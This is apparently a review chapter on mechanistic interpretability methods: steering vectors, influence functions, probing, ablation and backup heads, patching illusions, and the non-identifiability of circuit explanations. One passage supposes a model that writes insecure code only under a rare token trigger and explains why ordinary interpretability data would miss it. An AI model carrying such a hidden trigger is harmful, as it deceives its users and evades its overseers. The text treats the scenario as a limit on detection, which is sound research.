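Goodfire found that features from chat data worked better than features from web text for changing how Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, behaves in conversation, but it published no figures for the comparison. The company says this is because many features that shape a reply are active on the special markers that structure a conversation, which ordinary web pages lack.

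Circuits found on template sentences come from an even narrower range of inputs. The indirect-object circuit, for example, was found using sentences about giving things to people, all built from 15 templates. For anything that depends on sentence structure, the sample size is 15. Even if the templates were a random selection of such sentences, a mechanism that played no part in any of them could still handle up to 18% of the rest. (The 3/n rule gives 20% because it slightly overestimates for small samples.) In Chinchilla, much of the researchers' explanation no longer held when just the answer letters were changed from A, B, C and D.

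Steering vectors provide a practical test of whether an interpretation carries over. To make one, researchers average a layer's activations over responses that show some trait, such as formality, and subtract the average over responses that do not. The difference is a direction, v, which they add to the activations a while the model is writing, with strength α:

a′ = a + αv

If v really represents formality, it should make emails more formal as well as the responses it came from.

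In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two chat models. For several sets, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this, because a vector that shifts half of the answers by 3 in the right direction and half by 1 in the wrong direction still has an average shift of 1 in the right direction. The question format was part of the problem. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was B than when it was A, although the researchers had balanced the letters in the data.

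They also changed the instructions in the prompt, for example by having the user ask for the opposite trait. The steering vectors often still worked, but less well on average, and they tended to transfer worse when the new instructions changed the model's ordinary behaviour. This is a drawback because people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short general questions, then used them on summaries and emails. Many vectors had less effect on these new tasks, especially summaries, though the one for the style of a tweet had more. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a different AI model judged the new tasks on a different scale.

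*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes vectors intended to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge cues in the prompt. Vectors from every dataset tried worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, even when they had no effect on their own dataset. How well a vector worked depended mainly on the dataset it was tested on, so a vector that fails on one dataset may still work on another.

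A steering vector that works may not be the only direction for a behaviour. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so the choice of prompts partly determined which direction a researcher would associate with each behaviour. Braun also found that vectors were less reliable when the directions from individual examples varied more, which makes this variation a useful warning sign.

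A behaviour that appears only under an unusual trigger is especially hard to study. A model might write insecure code only when the prompt contains one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, so a collection of ordinary text may never include the right one. The parts of the model responsible for the behaviour could then stay inactive throughout. Ablating them would not change the model's output on that text, and an autoencoder trained on it would have no examples of their activity to learn from.

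When the data examined doesn't activate part of a network, researchers can partly overcome this limit by activating that part artificially. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. The same technique could reveal what an inactive neuron does even if nobody knows what triggers it. But researchers would have to try every neuron, and they could still miss a behaviour that needs several neurons to be active at once.

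### Tracing behaviour to training examples

To explain why a network learned a behaviour, researchers have to trace it to the training data. The most direct method is to remove one example, train the network again and compare the results. Testing a billion examples this way would take a billion training runs. Influence functions instead estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more or less in training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for a training example z and an output q as

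influence = g_q · H⁻¹g_z

Here g_z is a list with one number per parameter, giving how steeply the loss on example z rises as that parameter increases. The list g_q gives the same for q, the output that researchers want to explain. H describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change, and researchers use H⁻¹ to calculate how far the parameters would move if z were removed. A positive result means removing z would raise the loss on q, so z helped the model to produce q.

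For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and always predicts the number θ. Its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². After training on ten numbers with an average of 5, θ is 5. One of the ten is 14, and we want to know how it affected the loss on the number 3. The slope of the loss is 5 − 14 = −9 for the 14 and 5 − 3 = 2 for the 3. The curvature is 1, so the influence is −9 × 2 = −18. Dividing by the ten examples gives a prediction that removing the 14 would lower the loss by 1.8. Retraining without the 14 would change θ to 4 and lower the loss from 2 to 0.5, a drop of 1.5.

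The estimate is roughly right here, where the formula's assumptions hold, but those assumptions usually fail for language models. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers rarely train for that long. Random variation between training runs can also change the effect of removing an example. And if 1,000 web pages state the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact from those pages.

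The full H is also far too large to use, since it has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ for GPT-2 XL. The simplest approximation, GradSim, leaves out the curvature and compares only slopes. K-FAC describes the curvature of each layer with much smaller grids. Researchers still have to calculate slopes for every training example they want to score.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, needed over an hour of preparation even for a small model, with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers analysed. A rival method used about 120 times as much computation per comparison and gave poor estimates.

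Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied EK-FAC to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The method still required so much computation that they could only use models smaller than the one behind the AI assistant whose responses they were studying. Patterns of influence varied with model size, so they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant's larger model. They also used models that had not yet had assistant training. Their results therefore concern how a response became possible, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

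### Whether influence scores find the right examples

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores by retraining. They trained small models once on all the data and once without the sentences that had a chosen property. They kept the test cases that only the model with all the data got right, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training examples had the property.

The figure was as high as 86% for the rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", about 30% for the rule behind "the boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. An ordinary keyword search did better on "himself", where all of its top results had the property.

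A low figure does not always mean that the method failed. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", although it does not contain "himself". For facts, 66% of the top examples from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Mentions of Paris alone might make a model more likely to guess Paris. But short fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." also scored highly, which the researchers attribute to how they scaled the scores.

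Retraining didn't show where the models had learned most of the facts. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 18.8% in one model and 20.5% in another. The models may have learned many facts indirectly, or the filters may have missed some of the relevant sentences.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call finding the most influential training data a fundamental open problem. Their method adjusts the model to make a piece of generated text more likely, and separately less likely, then finds the training examples whose loss changes most. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the search from outputs to the model's internal parts, and tests the results by changing the training data and checking whether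 circuits form differently.

### Matching text, and data that nobody can see

A simpler approach is to look for a model's output in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. The tool finds long stretches of the output that also appear word for word in the training data, retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks these documents by keyword similarity. It is fast because it uses an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows. Repeated halving narrows a trillion positions to one in about 40 steps.

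A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that this document led the model to write them. OLMoTrace also misses sources that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a similar problem with computer code, where every renamed variable interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the fragments that still matched were so short that many documents contained them, and the true source no longer ranked first.

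All these methods need the training data, but many companies publish a model's parameters without it. An outsider with the parameters can estimate how a given passage would have affected the model, but cannot tell whether the passage was in the training data or repeat the training without that passage. Searching the public web doesn't solve the problem, because the developer may have left out a matching page or used private documents that no search can find. If such a model recommends a particular medicine, an outsider can't reliably tell whether it learned to do so from a medical journal or an advertisement.

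## What experiments on a network can and cannot show

People who have a network's parameters but not its training data can still experiment on the network. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) divide these experiments into observation, which leaves the network unchanged, and intervention, which alters part of it. Observation can show that a layer's activations contain a piece of information, but an intervention is needed to show that the network uses it. Interventions can also mislead.

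### Information a network holds but does not use

The usual tool for observation is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer registers that the subject of a sentence is plural. They record the layer's activations a₁ to aₙ on many labelled sentences, then fit weights w and an offset b so that the total

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

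is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe is also right about new sentences, the information is present in the layer. Barez and colleagues write that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether probes could recover things like grammatical categories and sentence length. They caution that researchers need to think carefully about what the presence of information allows them to conclude.

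A layer with three neurons shows the difficulty. Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are". The first two neurons each have an activation of 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, while the third is 0 on all these sentences. The rest of the model computes the score for "are" as

score = a₁ + 2a₃

A probe that reads only the second neuron is right every time, but the model doesn't use that neuron, so ablating it doesn't change the model's output. Setting the first neuron to zero makes the model treat every subject as singular.

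Real networks have plenty of room for information they don't use. Each layer of neurons in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, but it adds its results to a running total of only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions in the layer's activations therefore have no effect on anything later in the network, though a probe can still read information along them.

A probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent either. For example, a linear probe would miss a property that depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is active, although a later layer could easily compute it.

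### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Researchers can ask two things about a part that a network might use: how much performance the network loses without it, and how much it keeps with only that part left. Let m be a measure of performance, such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, and let C be a part or a set of parts. Then

necessity of C = [m(whole model) − m(model without C)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

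sufficiency of C = [m(C alone) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" is the model with every part ablated. Circuit researchers often call the second score "faithfulness", and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it by this formula. This is narrower than faithfulness to the network's actual computation, because it compares only outputs.

Suppose a model has to complete "Paris is full of tourists. The Eiffel Tower is in". One route through the model recalls where the tower is, and another copies the city from the first sentence. The model scores 1 (full performance) with either route alone and 0 with neither. Ablating one route leaves the score at 1, so that route's necessity is (1 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 0. Keeping only that route also gives a score of 1, so its sufficiency is 1. The same is true of the other route. Testing only necessity, one route at a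 time, would therefore lead to the conclusion that neither route matters.

The two scores depend on how the routes combine:

| How two routes combine | Necessity of each | Sufficiency of each | Necessity of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The separate necessity scores add up to 0, 2 or 1, so they are not shares of the credit.

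In the first case, only a joint ablation shows that the model needs at least one of the routes. If three routes are each sufficient, ablating any two still changes nothing, so testing every pair is not enough. The number of joint tests soon becomes unmanageable, as it does in the search for circuits. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small has three name mover heads and eight backups, and the model has about 9 × 10¹⁵ possible groups of eleven heads.

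### Backup behaviour in language models

Wang and colleagues found that backup heads in that circuit nearly hide the effect of the main heads, the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the backups respond. When the name movers were removed, the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

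In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a larger model, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters, when it completed factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most layers and statements, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

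Later layers compensated in two ways. Another attention layer contributed more to the answer, and some layers of neurons that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer directly added 2 to the score, ablating it would lower the score by only about 0.6, so an experimenter would underestimate its direct contribution by a factor of more than three.

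Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 Small developed backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so the backups in that model must have another cause. They speculate that training sometimes damages parts of a network, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this.

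In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text, and found that the models compensated for the loss. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected. Part of the effect comes from a rescaling step at the end of the network, which divides the running total by its overall size. If removing a head shrinks the total by 10%, dividing by the smaller size makes every remaining contribution about 11% larger, even though no other part has taken over the head's function.

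Gong and colleagues found a way to look for backups that takes fewer evaluations than testing every group. They ablate each candidate head, first in the intact model and then with the main heads already removed, and measure the damage each time. The heads whose effect grows most are the most likely backups. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 Small, this takes 284 evaluations. The method scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means that every known backup ranks above every other head and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Holding the final rescaling and similar steps fixed raised the score to 0.98, so rescaling does not explain these backups.

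The method must start from a set of main heads, so it can extend a known circuit but cannot find a pair of hidden routes by itself. It also worked less well elsewhere. Across four mechanisms, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

It is also unclear whether backups are idle until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that many are already active as counterweights, which push against the right answer in proportion to the signal from another part. When researchers remove that signal, the counterweight stops pushing, which looks as if a backup had started repairing the damage.

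To test this, they studied how four language models judge statements true or false. They set the one or two most important neurons in each model to a series of values and measured the contribution of later parts. Their proposed rule is

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the important neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. Each later part has fixed values of "own" and γ. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the part lowers the score for the right answer by 1 in the intact model (λ = 1) and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is gone (λ = 0). If a part switched on only after a failure, its effect on the score would instead stay constant at first and then rise as λ fell.

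Of 81 later parts, 68 responded to the important neurons in line with this rule, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three values of λ also predicted the results at two values in between fairly well, although other smooth curves might too. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against treating all compensation as an emergency response, but most of it comes from one task with a one-word answer. The two accounts differ on what the backup does when nothing is missing, but on either account, ablating the main part alone understates what that part does.

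### How the choice of test changes the score

Ablating part of a network means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value affects what researchers have to explain with a circuit. Zero ablation removes everything the part contributes, while mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of prompts and so keeps whatever those prompts have in common. Resampled ablation uses the part's activation from another prompt, as in activation patching.

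For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues took averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Those sentences should also be completed with a name, so mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next. The circuit then has to account only for which name the model predicts. With zero ablation, it would also have to account for why the model predicts a name at all. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) therefore argues that the ablation is part of the definition of the task.

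Miller and colleagues showed that the connections a circuit needs can depend on how they are tested. They used a tiny transformer built from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each character's position. Resampling, which replaces the connection's value with its value on another text, leaves the positions unchanged, so the circuit works without that connection. Zeroing the connection destroys the positions, so the circuit needs it. An earlier study had evaluated three automatic search methods that used resampling, but it scored them against the circuit needed under zeroing, and all three appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to test connections as the third did, and compared all three with the circuit needed under resampling. All three then found it perfectly.

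Ordinary choices of method also changed the score of the indirect-object circuit, which originally kept 87% of the model's performance. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole heads or individual connections, whether they replaced activations with averages or with resampled values, and whether they treated positions in the sentence separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below zero, which means the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one. Ablating connections at specific positions most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, but this method gave a median score well over 100%. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed used the same procedure.

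The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the gap between the right and wrong answers is 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit on one prompt, and 0.5 and 1 on another. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of difference in the real data. They also found higher scores when the repeated name came first in the sentence. On single prompts, the score sometimes reached tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many cases where the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

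Ahmad and colleagues explain why replacing a neuron's activation may not remove its signal at all. Suppose the activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, removes the difference. Setting it to 0 (zero ablation) exaggerates the "false" signal, because 0 is four times as far below the midpoint as 3 is. Using the mean activation avoids this on average, but the mean can still be far from the midpoint for an individual statement.

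### Comparing methods on fixed tests

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to make comparisons between methods fairer. MIB fixes the tasks and the altered prompts that supply replacement values, and it keeps some test examples private. It also scores each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so researchers cannot pick the size that makes their method look best.

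The benchmark separates two aims that earlier scores had mixed. One measure gives higher scores to circuits that perform better, so leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely can raise a circuit's score. The other measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's in either direction. A circuit with 120% of the model's performance therefore scores better than an exact match on the first measure and worse on the second.

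Mueller and colleagues also included a model that they had trained to use a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best method scored 0.81 at identifying the circuit's connections. Patching each connection in turn scored only 0.28, although it measures each effect exactly instead of estimating it. The researchers ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the low score. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time, so its results may not predict what happens when several are missing.

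Searches that took replacement values from altered prompts found better circuits than searches that used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also evaluates circuits with altered prompts, so the result does not show that this choice is best for every purpose. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams later improved circuit search by combining several methods and filtering out parts whose effects were unstable. A fixed benchmark can show that one method beats another under the same conditions, but researchers still have to decide whether those conditions suit their question.

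### Patching through an unused pathway

Researchers often want to find a feature's direction, which may involve many neurons, so they patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activations alone. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

patched activations = a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B)v

The amount in brackets is how far apart the two inputs are along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the patch can change the answer as expected even when the model does not store the feature along v.

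In the three-neuron layer, for example, the activations are (1, 1, 0) for a plural subject and (0, 0, 0) for a singular one, and the score for "are" is a₁ + 2a₃. Patching the second neuron from the plural sentence into the singular one has no effect because the score doesn't depend on it. Patching the third has no effect because it is 0 in both sentences. But patching along the direction halfway between these two neurons' axes, v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, does change the score. The two sentences' activations differ by 1/√2 along v, so the patched activations are (0, ½, ½) and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the same as for a plural subject.

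The patch switches the answer without changing the first neuron, the only one the model uses for this task. It takes the difference between the sentences from the second neuron and adds half of it to the third, where it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the second neuron's "disconnected" and one like the third's "dormant". A computer search for directions that change the answer can easily find a mixture of the two.

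They found an example in GPT-2 Small, where a search of one layer of neurons produced a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions in the sentence, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. They argue that such directions probably exist in every layer of neurons between two parts of a model that communicate a feature. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that does appear to carry the names' positions, and confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider patching safer in the running total between layers than inside a layer of neurons.

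Ahmad and colleagues note that later work contests the claim that patching acts through dormant pathways. One possible reason for the disagreement is that we can also describe the second and third neurons using v and a direction at right angles to it, (0, 1, −1)/√2. For a plural subject, v raises the score for "are" by 1 and the other direction lowers it by 1. On this description, v carries the feature and affects the output, but the other direction always cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that such cancelling pairs could exist in a network but think it implausible that a network would use them in so many layers. Patching alone cannot show which description is right, since both imply the same result.

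### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

A similar problem arises when engineers try to correct facts in a model. If we patch activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and the model answers "Paris", the patched part evidently carries information about the location. It seems natural to edit the fact there. One method adds a small correction to a layer's grid of parameters W:

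new output = Wh + (k · h)u

Here h is the layer's input. The list k is chosen so that k · h is large when the text is about the Eiffel Tower and close to zero otherwise, and u pushes the answer towards, say, "Rome".

In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested the link between finding where a network stores a fact and editing that fact. Makelov and colleagues summarise the result as showing that this kind of edit works whether or not the edited parameters contain the fact. Where a fact appears to be stored is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

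This may be because the correction in the formula adds a push towards "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up, which it can do without changing where the model looks up "Paris". Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to an edit of this kind, so an edit can also work through a dormant pathway, as in their illusion.

In some studies, editing one fact in a model often failed to change related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still recommend taking the Paris metro to reach it. A successful edit gives engineers some control over an answer, but it is weak evidence about how the model originally produced that answer.

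### What interventions do establish

An ablation that changes the network's answer gives causal evidence, which no probe can provide, but only relative to the chosen replacement value. If the answer stays the same, the ablated part may be irrelevant, or another part may have compensated for it. Trying several replacement values and reporting how much the effect varies across prompts shows how far either result depends on the set-up.

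Comparing a chosen set of parts with random sets of the same size helps rule out the possibility that removing any such set would have had the same effect. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held eight other heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not compensate. Holding the eight heads their method selected reduced the gap between the right and wrong names by a further 0.90. Random sets of eight reduced it by 0.27 on average, but the reduction varied so much between sets that a single random set would have been a poor comparison. Mueller and colleagues also scored random circuits. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, these differed from the full model by an average of 0.75 across circuit sizes, compared with 0.02 for the best method's circuits.

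Removing the same number of other heads is a weak comparison if the chosen heads are unusually important. Gong and colleagues therefore tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the change in the output and their depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave a score of 0.40 for finding the backups, slightly worse than chance. The backups are therefore unlikely to respond to just any damage of that size.

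An intervention is more informative if researchers can predict the exact answer it should produce. Mueller and colleagues tested whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying. They looked for features that represent the carry, ran the model on 17 + 25, and replaced those features with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. A model that carries should then answer 32 instead of 42, a mistake that general damage to the model would rarely cause. With the search method that did best overall on their benchmark, the prediction was right in at most 65% of cases for Llama-3.1 8B and 35% for Gemma 2 2B. The models may not rely on a single carry, or the search may have missed the right features. Even a perfect score would not rule out other explanations that predict the same answers.

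## Why several explanations fit the same evidence

Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. They could be 4 and 6 or 3 and 7, and we cannot find out which by checking the sum again. Statisticians say the two numbers are not identifiable from this evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' standards for a valid explanation. Two explanations conflict if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

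### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search thoroughly. One has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. The network might check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it might check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either is true.

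The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values always matched the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A neuron can have several readings because a gate has only two values, while an activation can have many. Suppose a neuron adds up the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we treat anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both readings are correct, and a single richer description ("it counts the 1s") covers them both. Some of the 45,543 readings may therefore conflict only because the researchers limited them to two-valued gates.

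The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they patched those neurons' activations from one input into another. The network's output should then change exactly as the algorithm's would if the same intermediate value were swapped. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers tested two of 56 formulas for XOR on this network and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

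Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The true totals are higher because in this experiment the researchers skipped circuits that included most of the network.

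They also tested a network with about 117,000 connections that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so if the earlier layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Language models might have fewer alternative explanations than their size suggests, because they have to use the same neurons for many tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

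### Three explanations of how a network combines shuffles

Researchers have also reached conflicting explanations without setting out to find them. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with one layer of neurons to combine shuffles of five objects. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. These shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, and mathematicians understand this one completely. There are only 14,400 possible inputs.

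The explanation that Chughtai and colleagues proposed comes from representation theory, which studies how to write the members of a group as grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. In the simplest version, each shuffle is a 5×5 grid with a 1 wherever it moves an object from one place to another, and the numbers on the diagonal add up to the number of objects that stay in place. They proposed that the network works in three steps:

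1. It looks up the grids for the two shuffles.
2. It multiplies them to get the grid for the combined shuffle.
3. For each possible answer, it combines the result with the reverse of that answer and adds up the diagonal.

If the answer is right, reversing it puts all five objects back in place, and the diagonal adds up to 5. If it is wrong, at most three objects can be back in place, because a shuffle can't leave exactly one object out of place. The right answer therefore gets the highest score. The network studied used a 4×4 version of the grid, which lowers every total by 1. It also tracked whether each shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps.

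This explanation predicts that the scores for all 120 answers follow just two patterns, one for each of these properties. The two patterns accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers kept only these patterns, the network's loss on new inputs dropped by 70%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and described a different algorithm. They noticed that each shuffle adds one of only a few values to a neuron's total, and that this value often depends on where the shuffle moves one object.

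For example, a neuron might check whether the object that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. The first shuffle moves this object to some place, and adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's total if that is place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second shuffle moves the contents of some place to place 1, and adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if that is place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the two places are the same, the object ends in place 1 and the two values cancel. Otherwise the total is not zero. Because the neuron turns negative totals into zero, the network also needs a neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the object did not end in place 1.

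With 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, the network can identify any shuffle without multiplying grids. A set of shuffles that treat one object in the same way is called a coset. Stander and colleagues reported that they needed extensive effort to work out why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones. They wrote that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

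In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how neurons that only add numbers and cut off negative totals could multiply two grids. The team that proposed the coset explanation had not shown why the network uses those particular values. Many other sets of values would also cancel when they should, but some of them would nearly cancel when they should not, which would cause the network to make mistakes.

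According to Wu and colleagues, the network relies on a set of points that the grids move around. With four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle turns or reflects it so that the corners change places. With five objects, the points are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one pair of points, and the neurons for all 25 pairs together give the right answer the highest score. The neurons fit the first explanation because a grid moves the points, and they fit the coset explanation because following one point is the same as following one object.

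This also explained an earlier finding by Chughtai and colleagues that networks learn this 4×4 version of the grids much more often than another version of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the other version needs at least ten points, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

The researchers then turned the explanations into compact proofs that guarantee a network's accuracy, and tested them on 100 networks. The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. For another 45, it guaranteed almost nothing. The researchers inspected those networks and found that the new explanation did not fit them, for example because some pairs of points were missing. The two earlier descriptions of individual neurons were true of all 100 networks, including those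 that nobody could fully explain.

The failed proof does not refute the coset explanation, because a cleverer proof might have guaranteed more. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the causal experiments that Stander and colleagues had used to support the explanation, on a network that they knew could not use cosets. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so those experiments were weak evidence for the coset explanation.

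### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, is a simpler group task. Researchers have described two ways that networks do it. Both begin by placing each number at an angle on a circle.

In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their algorithm, with grids that rotate the circle. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for each possible answer c is

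clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is highest when c has the same angle as a + b.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes an algorithm that avoids multiplication. The network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and then doubles the angle of that point. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°. Their average is at 60°, and doubling this gives 120°, which is 4 o'clock. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score as

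pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre of the circle. For 1 + 3 it is 0.87. For 1 + 7 it is zero, because the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, so their average is at the centre and has no angle to double. The network compensates by also using circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

The clock and pizza algorithms always give the highest score to the same answer when the first factor is not zero, so a test that checked only whether answers were right could easily miss the difference. But only the pizza scores depend on how far apart a and b are, so researchers can identify the algorithm from the full set of scores.

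The original study of the pizza algorithm ran every possible input and confirmed that the neurons double the angle, but it did not explain how they do so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains this step as numerical integration, in which many neurons each contribute a small piece to a sum, as when estimating the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips.

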